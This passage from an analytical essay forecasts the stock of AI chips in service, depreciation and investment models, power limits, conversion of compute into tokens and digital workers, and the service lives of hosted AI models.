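Since then, sales have grown faster than Dean expected. He forecast production of 11 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and owners bought about 13 million. The stock he forecast for mid-2026 was about 16% below total sales and 8% above the estimate for running chips. The forecast has been good so far, given how uncertain the measurements are.

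The projection of 100 million by the end of 2027 could still prove too high or too low. If 2026 sales reach 33 million, selling another 47 million in 2027, 1.4 times as many, would take cumulative sales past 100 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total would reach about 134 million. For 100 million chips' worth of capacity to be running by the end of 2027, owners would need to buy it by about the end of September.

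Retirements would have made less difference to Dean's forecast than purchases. Adding his production figures for the next four years to his stock at the end of 2023 gives 105 million. Retiring 10% of the stock held at the start of each year lowers this to 98 million, close to his published total, and retiring 30% lowers it to 86 million. The accuracy of his forecast so far is therefore not evidence for any particular service life.

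### Why most spending can count as replacement

Brightman considers more than half of the big technology companies' 2026 capital spending to be replacement, even though so few chips are retiring, because he counts the value that assets lose while still in use. Gross investment is everything a company spends on new equipment and buildings, and net investment subtracts the value that its existing assets lose. For Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, Brightman puts gross investment in 2026 at $650 billion. Net investment is about $215 billion if the assets have a three-year life, and $125 billion if they have a two-year life. Even with a seven-year life, he finds that less than 60% of spending adds to the companies' capital.

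His figures are consistent with spreading the cost of each purchase evenly over its life, starting with a full year's share in the year of purchase. They imply spending of about $400 billion in 2025 and $255 billion in 2024. With a three-year life, the assets then lose

(650 + 400 + 255) ÷ 3 = $435 billion

in 2026, leaving $215 billion of net investment. Half of that loss, about $217 billion, comes from equipment bought in 2026 itself. A count of chips would treat the same equipment as brand new.

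Keeping the three-year life but changing the measure makes the replacement share fall sharply.

| What counts as replacement in 2026 | Amount | Share of 2026 purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value lost by assets bought in 2024–2026 | $435 billion | 67% |
| Original cost of assets bought in 2023 | $175 billion | 27% |
| Computing capacity of chips bought in 2023 | 1.3 million H100-equivalents | 4% |

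The first two rows cover the four companies' total capital spending, and the last covers AI chips worldwide. In the last two rows, owners retire their 2023 purchases after three years. The share drops from 67% in the first row to 27% in the second because equipment counts only when it leaves service, and to 4% in the third because computing capacity has grown much faster than spending. If chips instead stay in service for six years, the capacity retired in 2026 is under 1% of the capacity bought that year.

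The dollar estimates probably also overstate how much value the companies lose, because they appear to apply the same short life to all capital spending. Buildings and power equipment usually last much longer than chips.

A company would have to replace about a third of its installed base every year to maintain capacity if it switched its chips off after three years. Brightman argues that a three-year economic life makes this replacement rate necessary, but he accepts that the chips stay in service for longer. The company can therefore maintain its capacity without those replacements, though its chips lose value and its competitors may pull ahead.

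The right way to count chips in service is therefore to subtract the units that have been retired. Lost value still matters when forecasting purchases, because companies that can't earn back the value their chips lose will eventually find it harder to pay for new ones.

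## Letting money, power and demand determine new investment

A forecaster who sets the growth rate of purchases in advance eventually predicts spending that nobody could afford. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $755 billion in 2026. If that spending grew as fast as spending on AI chips has recently, by nearly 70% a year, it would reach about $28 trillion in 2033, a quarter of world GDP in 2024.

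Extrapolation is reasonable for a year or two, because companies have already ordered many of the chips. After that, purchases depend on how much owners expect the chips to earn, whether investors will pay for them, and how quickly suppliers can add chip factories and power. Revenue from chips already in service helps fund new ones, but the old chips also compete with the new ones for power and customers.

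### How much growth the installed base can pay for

Suppose each dollar's worth of installed hardware earns y dollars a year after running costs. If owners reinvest all of it and raise no other money, the dollar value of the stock grows at

growth rate = y − δ

If hardware pays for itself in two years (y = 0.5) and δ = 0.25, the stock grows at a rate of 0.25 a year. For spending to grow by nearly 70% a year (g = 0.52), owners would have to buy hardware worth 77% of the stock (g + δ) every year. Earnings would cover about two thirds of that, and the rest would have to come from other profits, shareholders or lenders.

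If growth stopped, purchases would only need to match δ, and the same earnings would be enough to pay for them twice. A shortage of finance would therefore slow growth long before it stopped owners from replacing old chips.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) calculate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that services from new AI data centres could soon add about as much to US output as the investment itself has. This assumes current prices and high utilisation, and they warn that short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand create risks over the medium term. Owners could reinvest only part of the added output, because some of it goes to wages and taxes.

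### GATE's loop from computing power to output and back

In *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, purchases are a result of the calculation. An imaginary planner divides each year's world output between consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and other capital. The compute stock Q, measured in operations per year, then follows the usual balance equation:

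change in Q = i × H − δ × Q

Here H is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides, and i is the spending that actually becomes hardware. Total spending is higher than i because of adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding quickly. Let x be the hardware added in a year as a share of the stock, and let s be total spending as a share of what the whole stock would cost at ordinary prices. *GATE*'s cost equation then becomes

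s = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a)

The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise as the industry expands faster, and with χ = 4, expanding quickly is very expensive. The parameter *a* is roughly the number of years the industry needs to expand without strain. Epoch AI sets it at two years because chip factories have typically taken 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

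| Hardware added in a year, as a share of the stock | Total spending, as a share of the stock's ordinary cost | Cost compared with ordinary prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 13% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 69% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 188% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 10 times |

More hardware raises output, so the planner can afford to buy even more. The planner uses some of the computing power to train larger models, which can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the rest to run them as "digital workers".

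The tasks that AI can't do yet limit this process. *GATE*'s default values imply that output would rise by only 50% if AI did unlimited amounts of a third of all tasks, displaced workers didn't move to other tasks, and other capital stayed the same.

| Parameter | Default | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World output at the start, per year | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion |
| Spending on compute at the start, per year | $200 billion | $50–800 billion |
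| Exponent χ | 4 | 3–5 |
| Timescale a | 2 years | 1–4 years |
| Depreciation of compute, per year | 30% | – |
| Depreciation of other capital, per year | 6.5% | 0.3–20% |
| Ceiling on usable compute, operations per year | 2 × 10³⁸ | 8.6 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10⁴¹ |

Epoch AI derived the 30% depreciation rate for compute from failures alone, citing a finding that chips in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Most of Titan's chips never failed, and the average probably leaves out many of those.

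The depreciation rate matters more in *GATE* than in the simple balance equation because the planner also pays the premium for speed on replacements. The table shows the effect of changing δ while hardware prices stay constant.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly spending that keeps the stock constant, as a share of its ordinary cost | 13% | 69% |
| Growth if yearly spending equals the stock's ordinary cost | 30% | 7% |
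| Spending that makes the stock grow 2.5-fold a year, as a multiple of its ordinary cost | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| Stock on a plateau, in years' worth of spending | 7.5 | 1.4 |

On the plateau, the higher rate cuts the stock by 81% with adjustment costs and by 67% without them. The 81% figure is probably too high, because a chip industry that had delivered the same amount of computing power every year for a decade would already have the factories it needed and shouldn't have to charge extra for replacements.

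The adjustment costs also seem too steep to fit the recent boom. *GATE* starts in 2025 with enough hardware to perform 10²⁸ operations per year for running AI. Spending $200 billion a year would make that stock grow about 2.7-fold a year, close to the measured rate. But the roughly five million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2024 could perform about 15 times as many operations. Epoch AI chose a low figure because it doubted that all existing hardware could be used for AI.

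Starting from those five million, the same equations give growth of only 13% a year, or 32% if spending rises to the $381 billion that the five companies invested in 2025. The real stock roughly tripled that year. One possible reason for the gap is that *GATE* counts scarcity twice, since the price of an H100 may already include a premium for it.

### Why short-lived hardware adjusts quickly

*The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) models an economy with both AI hardware and conventional capital. AI hardware raises productivity and provides digital services cheaply. When something pushes the AI stock off its normal path, half the gap closes in about seven quarters, while conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust.

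Most of the difference comes from how fast each kind of capital needs replacing. Suppose a temporary subsidy leaves the AI stock 20% above its path. Retirements are then also 20% higher than normal, so the excess shrinks even if purchases simply return to normal. If retirements alone closed the gap, its half-life would be

half-life = ln 2 ÷ δ

A half-life of seven quarters implies a δ of about 0.4 a year, and a half-life of ten years implies about 0.07. The lower rate is close to *GATE*'s rate for other capital. The higher rate is above *GATE*'s 30% for compute, but the retirement rate in Rice's model may not be 0.4, because purchases in that model also respond to the gap.

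After seven quarters, the AI stock would be 10% above its path. Conventional capital with the same initial excess and a ten-year half-life would still be nearly 18% above its path.

Rice also finds that modest changes in gross spending can cause large swings in measured AI investment while the stock barely changes. If a stock of 100 units loses 33 a year and grows by 3, its owners buy 36. If they cut purchases by 5%, they buy 34.2 and the stock grows by 1.2. Net investment falls 60%, but the stock is less than 2% smaller than it would have been. For capital that loses 6.5 units a year, the same 5% cut lowers net investment by only 16%.

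The effect is much weaker while purchases are growing quickly, because few of them are replacements. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year and δ is 0.4, a 5% cut in purchases lowers net investment by about 7%. Net investment should therefore become more volatile as the boom slows. Growth in US spending on computers and related equipment already varies a good deal. Carpinelli and colleagues report annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% for the first three quarters of 2025. Those figures are for gross spending, so they don't test Rice's explanation.

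In Rice's baseline, reducing quarterly depreciation by two percentage points benefits households as much as 0.36% more consumption would. A compute tax of the same size eventually reduces the AI stock by about a fifth. The tax has such a large effect because it adds to the yearly cost of owning hardware:

cost of owning a dollar of hardware = required return + depreciation + tax

For example, if the required return is 1.5% a quarter and depreciation is 10%, a 2% tax on the hardware's value raises the cost of ownership from 11.5% to 13.5%. If the capital share of output is one third, as Wachter and Wachter assume, owners would want 21% less hardware, close to Rice's result. With a half-life of seven quarters, about half of that reduction would happen within two years.

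### What companies' spending implies about their expectations

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from investment to the beliefs that would justify it. They assume companies keep investing until another dollar of hardware earns just enough to cover 25% depreciation and a 15% return. The hardware stock that companies want then rises in proportion to productivity in the AI sector.

The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, which would maintain a stock worth 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they invest $2,452 billion, including forecasts for 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. If productivity jumps by a factor of m at the start, the model's spending over those four years is

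spending = 620 × (m − 1 + δ + 3 × δ × m)

The m − 1 term is the spending that enlarges the stock, and the other two terms cover one year of depreciation on the old stock and three years on the new one. Setting total spending to $2,452 billion gives m = 2.7, so AI productivity would have to rise 2.7-fold for the investment to break even.

This result depends moderately on the depreciation rate, δ. Recalculating the starting stock and the jump gives m = 1.9 with δ = 0.1 and m = 2.9 with δ = 0.3. If hardware loses value quickly, the companies' 2022 spending supported only a small stock, so their later spending is a bigger expansion.

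The calculation shows at most what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies may be overoptimistic, or may be racing to build capacity for customers that only some of them can win. Even when they treat each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor, they find that productivity must rise by a factor ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

### If the next boom does not come

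Wachter and Wachter assume that companies have a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in investment in each of two years after 2027. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty. This gives a 25% chance of no further boom, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Yearly investment then settles at $441 billion with no further boom, $1,186 billion with one or $3,192 billion with two, unless more booms follow later.

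The table follows the case with no further boom, in billions of dollars, if companies can adjust immediately.

| Year | Stock wanted for the following year | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 2,966 | 1,715 |
| 2029 | 2,966 | 741 |
| 2030 | 1,763 | −461 |
| 2031 onwards | 1,763 | 441 |

Companies build extra capacity in 2028 because it has to be ready if the boom arrives. If neither chance brings a boom, they own more equipment than they want, even after a year's depreciation. In the equations, they then sell $461 billion of it in 2030. In practice they couldn't all sell at once, so they would mostly stop buying. Wachter and Wachter make the adjustment gradual by letting companies close a third of the gap between the equipment they own and the equipment they want each year.

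Spending ends at $441 billion in 2031, 60% below its 2027 level, even though the original productivity gain was real. But if performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year and chips took the same share of spending, that $441 billion would buy about twice the computing capacity that $1,090 billion bought in 2027.

The slump would be worse if the boom were a bubble. If AI productivity had not risen at all, companies would want only the original $620 billion of capital but would have about $2,160 billion after their spending through 2027. With 25% depreciation, they could stop buying for more than four years before their stock shrank to the level they wanted. With both stocks recalculated at 10% depreciation, they could stop for about seven years, so the length of the slump depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts.

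Wachter and Wachter expect falling share prices, missed debt payments and perhaps bankruptcies in such a case. Whoever took over the chips could still run them, so purchases of new chips would fall well before the installed base did.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) argues that investment based on overoptimistic share prices can have lasting effects even after prices correct. AI capital raises output and shifts income towards its owners, who save more of it than others would, and their savings can support further investment. The argument seems more plausible for buildings and power connections than for chips, which need replacing sooner. The lasting effects would also be smaller if prices corrected before much of this capital was built.

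*GATE* can't represent a future in which automation permanently falls short of expectations. Its users can make the planner uncertain about how far automation will go, which may delay investment, but AI always ends up doing every task in the model.

### Adding a limit on electricity

*GATE*'s ceiling on usable compute is too high to stand in for a shortage of electricity. It limits the energy used for computing to 1% of what the Earth receives from the sun, or about 1.6 million gigawatts, and assumes chips near their maximum efficiency. The equation is

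usable compute = Q ÷ (1 + Q ÷ ceiling)

At the default ceiling, the hardware in service in mid-2026 could grow 200 million-fold before half of it became unusable. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take about 21 years. Epoch AI leaves explicit limits on electricity supply and chip-making capacity for later versions.

Wachter and Wachter don't limit power either, but they convert their results into gigawatts. At $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the stocks they expect after 2030 would need 141 gigawatts with no further boom, 380 with one and 1,020 with two. They also cite a cost estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, which would cut these figures by more than two thirds. If AI's share is 70%, a RAND forecast they report implies demand of about 165 gigawatts from AI data centres in 2030. One further boom would require more than twice that at $12.5 billion per gigawatt.

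A forecaster can add a power limit directly:

growth in capacity = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

Amazon's plan to double its power by the end of 2027 implies growth of about 1.38-fold a year. OpenAI's computing capacity per watt has grown by about a third each year. A fleet that matched both rates could expand its computing capacity only 1.8-fold a year, however much money its owner had. After three years it would be 6 times its original size, compared with 16 times if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

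### Which assumptions have been checked against data

| Assumption | *GATE* | Wachter and Wachter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depreciation of AI capital | 30% a year, from chip failures | 25% a year, from a four-year life |
| Finance | The planner can use any part of world output | Investors supply any amount at a 15% return |
| Supply of chips and power | Costs rise with the speed of expansion | No explicit limit |
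| Long-run success of AI | Certain | Further booms may or may not come |

Some data support the depreciation rates, but neither rate measures how quickly owners retire AI chips. Wachter and Wachter also apply their 25% rate to everything the five companies buy, including buildings and Amazon's warehouses. They report that splitting AI capital into two parts doesn't change their main conclusions.

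Wachter and Wachter also checked the usual assumption that adjustment costs rise with the square of investment, and found that it doesn't fit. After a single jump in productivity, companies facing such costs would expand fastest at first and then slow down. The five companies' spending instead rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and their forecasts imply 98% in 2026. Repeated good news about AI could explain some of the acceleration. Wachter and Wachter point to manufacturing lead times and power infrastructure, which delay new capacity more than they raise its price. For the first two years after an order, extra money may add very little capacity, but capacity can rise quickly once a factory or power line is finished.

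Neither model tests its assumption about finance. Wachter and Wachter chose their 2.7-fold productivity gain to match the spending data, so it isn't a test of their model. A better test would be whether the companies' AI revenue grows enough to justify the investment.

Until then, a forecaster could use orders and construction plans for the next two years. For later years, the forecaster could calculate separately how much hardware the owners would want, could finance and could power. Purchases for each year equal the lowest of these three amounts, and the resulting stock changes what owners earn and how much power is free the year after.

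## Converting installed hardware into running AI systems

The number of chips in service doesn't by itself show how much AI they run. Some chips are still waiting to be installed, probably more than half do work for someone other than the leading AI developers, and a running chip completes only a fraction of the operations it is rated for. An estimate has to multiply through all of these steps:

tokens per second = rated operations per second of all chips × share running × developer's share × share used for inference × utilisation ÷ operations per token

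Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve.

### Who uses the chips

At the end of 2025 Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only 69% of that capacity was running, with a 90% interval of 55–88%. About half of the running capacity served Google's cloud business. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, used perhaps 35% of that half and perhaps 57% of the other. Together, these shares give DeepMind 46% of the running capacity, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says both shares involve a lot of guesswork.

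The share of sold capacity that is running depends on how long chips wait between sale and use, and estimating it from a single typical delay can give the wrong answer. Suppose the total capacity sold triples each year, two thirds of the chips wait a year, and the rest start at once. Then 56% of the capacity sold is running, but a forecaster who applied the one-year delay to every chip would estimate 33%.

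The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much AI hardware five developers used at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

| Developer | Capacity used | 90% interval | Share of world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
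| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

If chips took two quarters to start running instead of one, the world total would be about 12 million, so *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. OpenAI's capacity is fairly well established. Epoch AI derived it from the company's disclosed power use, and a separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. Including the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers could raise OpenAI's capacity by up to 25%.

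Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the higher world total and 51% of the lower one. Much of the remainder runs recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see and may take about half of Meta's running capacity. Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the rest, but says likely uses include smaller language model developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI for images, audio, biology and robotics.

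The leading developers' share of the world's running capacity has been rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of that capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years. If the world's capacity instead grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate measured to mid-2026, their share doubles in about 19 months. Their share can't keep rising this fast for long, because once the two companies use most of the world's chips, their capacity can grow only as fast as the world's.

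Developers can also gain capacity by renting hardware that another company has already installed. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceX's own AI lab, SpaceXAI, had been using. The installed base stayed the same, but Anthropic could run more AI and SpaceXAI could run less.

### How developers divide their share

Companies divide their compute between research and inference differently. OpenAI's split was roughly even in 2025, while Epoch AI interprets reported figures for Anthropic to mean that it spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, a 60–40 split.

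Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Revenue grew 14-fold over the same period. A forecaster who assumed that half of Anthropic's compute served customers would therefore have overestimated that share nearly twofold.

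Some of the compute that doesn't serve customers is also used to run models. At least 66% of the bill went to training, research and internal use, and internal use means Anthropic's staff running its model, Claude. Developers also run copies of a model during training when they have it generate its own training data. In his 2025 forecast, Dean guessed that in 2026 a leading company would use 20% of its compute to generate such data, 28% to serve customers and 40% for training runs.

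Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, accounted for about 12% of research compute spending at MiniMax, a Chinese developer (90% interval 6–24%, excluding its video models). It considers this share similar to OpenAI's. Most of the remaining spending probably went to experiments.

### From operations to tokens

Chips running a language model can be busy even when their utilisation is low, because they often spend more time moving data than calculating. They have to read the model's weights from memory before generating each new token. One read can serve many users, so serving more users at once raises the total output.

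Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. If the rack serves B users together, then before any allowance for inefficiency

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time needed for calculation and the second is the time needed for moving data. With 100 users, moving data takes 919 milliseconds, calculation takes only 150, and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 870 users, the two times are about equal and output reaches 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users after that only makes each of them wait longer.

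Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Allowing for these losses and adding a common software technique, Epoch estimates that a rack can produce 400,000 output tokens a second. That is enough for about 11,000 users at 35 tokens a second each, roughly the slowest speed users accept.

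The length of each request matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if requests are 8,000 tokens long, 6 billion if they are 25,000 and 500 million if they are 128,000. The longer requests are typical of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If agents replaced short questions and answers, the same chips might produce a fortieth as much output.

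These speeds also show that a count of running copies can be ambiguous. One copy on a rack can work on thousands of tasks at once, and Dean counts each task as a copy. Two forecasts of the number of copies can therefore differ a thousandfold only because they define "copy" differently.

### A worked estimate for OpenAI

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to estimate how many human workdays of tasks the tokens could cover. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* makes this estimate for autumn 2025. Its assumptions for utilisation, operations per token and tokens per workday can be combined with the later estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. World totals give the same capacity: 20 million H100-equivalents sold, 80% of them running, and 11% of those running used by OpenAI.

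| Step | Middle value | Range | High ÷ low | Share of final uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's capacity | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | 2% |
| Share used for inference | 50% | 40–60% | 1.5 | 1% |
| Utilisation | 12% | 5–30% | 6 | 17% |
| Operations per token | 245 billion | 100–600 billion | 6 | 17% |
| Tokens per human workday | 1.4 million | 0.24–8 million | 33 | 64% |

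The range for the inference share is an assumption, and the middle values in the last three rows are geometric midpoints. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the middle values give

1.74 million × 50% × 1,979 trillion × 12% ÷ 245 billion = about 840 million tokens a second

That is 73 trillion tokens a day, or the work of 52 million people on tasks the model can do. If the errors are independent and each range is a 90% interval, the result ranges from about 20 to 270 trillion tokens a day, and from 6 million to 470 million workers. The last column of the table compares the squared logarithms of the ratios beside it, because independent errors combine this way when the steps are multiplied.

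Almost two thirds of the uncertainty in this range comes from the number of tokens that equal a day's work, so better data on chips would barely narrow it. Epoch AI calculates its low figure by assuming that people think at 380 words a minute for eight hours. It bases its high figure on software tasks that take a person an hour, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens.

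Recent use suggests even the high figure may be too low. Meta's 85,000 employees reportedly used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million each per day, most of them probably text the models read rather than wrote. At that rate, OpenAI's 73 trillion daily tokens would cover only 3 million workers. Nobody knows how much of a day's work those tokens did, though. AI energy forecasts run into the same problem, and *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes the number of tokens needed per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

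Epoch AI's own median was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch started with 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, a little over half the figure in the table. It then averaged its chip-based estimate with one based on the number of ChatGPT messages, which came to only about 20 trillion tokens a day. Judging by the message count, the middle values for utilisation and operations per token are probably somewhat optimistic. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000 workers.

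These totals cover only tasks that the model can already do. Most jobs also include tasks it can't do, so the totals don't mean that AI could replace that many employees.

### Software progress and effective capacity

Better software can improve old chips as well as new ones, but some gains come only with new hardware. A GB200 has more memory than an H100 and can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and no update will give an H100 either advantage. Effective capacity combines both kinds of progress, so

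growth rate of effective capacity = growth rate of installed base + growth rate of software efficiency

If hardware grows 2.6-fold a year (a continuous rate of 0.96) and software efficiency grows threefold (1.10), effective capacity grows 7.8-fold a year (2.06).

The growth rate of software efficiency is much more disputed than that of hardware. Published estimates of the yearly fall in the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability range from about threefold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things.

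| Yearly gain in training efficiency | What it measures | Effective capacity with 2.6-fold hardware growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 3-fold | Training compute needed to predict text equally well | 8-fold a year |
| About 6-fold | Training compute needed for the same score across many benchmarks | 16-fold a year |
| 16- to 60-fold | Training compute needed to catch up with abilities that another model already has | 42- to 156-fold a year |

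The highest estimates are the least suitable for a forecast of effective capacity. A developer that is catching up can copy methods that already work and train its model on a stronger model's answers. A leader building something new can do neither, so the frontier may not advance as fast. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers trained their models for similar questions, which would help less with other work.

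All three rates also concern training, and the gain for inference can be smaller. Suppose a developer needs only a third of the training compute because it can shrink both the model and the training data by the same factor. The operations per token then fall by a factor of only about 1.7 (the square root of 3). I would not multiply the number of copies by any of these rates without separate evidence about inference.

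In speculative decoding, the software technique included in the rack estimate above, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Epoch AI calculates that this raises a system's total output by 1.6 to 2 times on the same chips. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Anthropic says its profit margins did not fall, so most of that saving probably came from efficiency.

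Older chips don't always get the full benefit of efficiency gains. Storing a model's weights as 4-bit numbers reduces the memory they take up on an H100, but only newer chips can also speed up the calculations by doing them in 4-bit arithmetic.

### What old chips can't run

A fleet of old chips may have ample nominal computing power and still be unable to run the largest models well. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes even at four bits each. They barely fit on a server with eight H100s, and the server also needs memory for the text of every task in progress, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens. The table shows how many tasks fit into the remaining memory.

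| | Eight H100s | GB200 rack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total memory | 640 GB | 13,400 GB |
| Left after loading the model | 140 GB | 12,900 GB |
| Tasks of 8,000 tokens | 500 | 46,000 |
| Tasks of 128,000 tokens | 31 | 2,900 |
| Long tasks per H100-equivalent | 4 | 16 |

An H100-equivalent of new hardware can therefore hold about four times as many long tasks as an actual H100. Speed is also a problem for H100s. At the memory speed Dean lists, eight H100s take 17 milliseconds to read 500 gigabytes, or 58 milliseconds at the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI measured. At 58 milliseconds, each user would receive about 17 tokens a second, half the acceptable minimum. Speculative decoding could raise that to about 50, so in this case better software might keep the old server useful.

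It would help less with a much larger model. Dean expected leading models to have roughly 10 trillion parameters by early 2027. At four bits each, the weights would take up 5,000 gigabytes, which fits in one GB200 rack but needs at least 63 H100s spread over eight servers. The H100s would have to exchange results between servers for every token, and slow connections could leave them idle.

Limited power can also rule out old chips, because they use more power for the same computing capacity. An H100 draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's power, compared with about 725 watts for each H100-equivalent in a GB200 rack. A gigawatt of server power can therefore run about 780,000 H100s, or GB200s equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s. The gap is much wider for chips as old as the V100s in DumpsterCluster.

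Old chips can still run smaller models, which keep improving. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to match today's best ones fairly soon, which would keep old hardware useful even if it can't run the newest systems. A forecast of how many copies of a leading model the world could run should exclude chips that can't run it efficiently, but a forecast of all AI use should include them.

### More copies, larger models or more research

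A developer whose computing capacity quadruples could run four times as many copies of its existing model. The extra copies would help with work that divides into separate tasks, such as answering customers' questions, but they wouldn't let the model solve a problem that is too hard for it.

The developer could instead use the extra capacity to train a better model. Suppose it quadruples the training compute by doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Each token from the new model then takes about twice as many operations, so the larger fleet can run only about twice as many copies as before, half as many as it could run of the old model. A forecast that tracks only the number of copies would include this smaller increase but miss the gain in capability.

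The same hardware can run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. Dean considers 1,000 inference chips of a type he imagines for 2027, together equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. They could run 440,000 parallel copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The faster arrangement produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total, but it might finish a long chain of reasoning in an hour instead of more than a day.

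Research uses capacity now in the hope of better models or cheaper inference later. AI systems that do some of the research compete for chips with the experiments they propose. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a lab limited by its experiments should run AI researchers only if their ideas are better than those of its best people. Dean's forecast for late 2027 reflects the same constraint, even though it assumes AI researchers far better than any human. It allocates 6% of the leading company's compute to running them and 35% to their experiments.

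## Tracking model releases, withdrawals and open weights

A forecaster can count hosted models in the same way as chips, with releases as the inflow and withdrawals as the retirements. When releases and service lives hold steady,

hosted models in service = releases per year × mean service life in years

If developers release 20 models a year and keep each one in service for 1.5 years on average, users can choose from 30.

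Service life affects the stock of models more than the stock of chips, because model releases grow more slowly than chip purchases. Suppose developers currently release 20 models a year, the rate grows 18% annually, and each model lasts exactly 1.5 years. About 27 models are then in service. If each model lasted one year, about 18 would be in service, or 31% fewer. Cutting the life of chips also by a third, from six years to four, lowered their stock by about 1% during rapid growth.

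### How long hosted models last

Developers announce withdrawals because customers build software that sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and those requests can fail once the model is gone. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. The dates for Gemini 1.5 Pro come from Google's cloud platform, and the latest changes come from Google's release notes and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces those notes. Some of the end dates are for planned withdrawals.

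| Model | Version or release date | End of API service | Life in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (second version) | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | May 24, 2024 | May 24, 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 5, 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
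| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 17, 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 2 |

OpenAI and Anthropic put a date in each version's name. This date can be a few weeks before the launch, so some of the model lifetimes calculated from it are slightly too long.

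Model lives seem to be getting shorter, but a table of withdrawn models exaggerates the trend because a model from 2026 can appear in it only if its life was short. Google released at least ten general-purpose Gemini models for regular use between May 7 and November 18, 2026. By mid-December it had replaced three of them, or announced that it would, after an average of three months. At the same release rate, about 19 a year, a three-month average life would imply about five models in service, but the other seven appear to be still running. The Kaplan–Meier method from the section on chip lives avoids this error by also counting the models that are still running.

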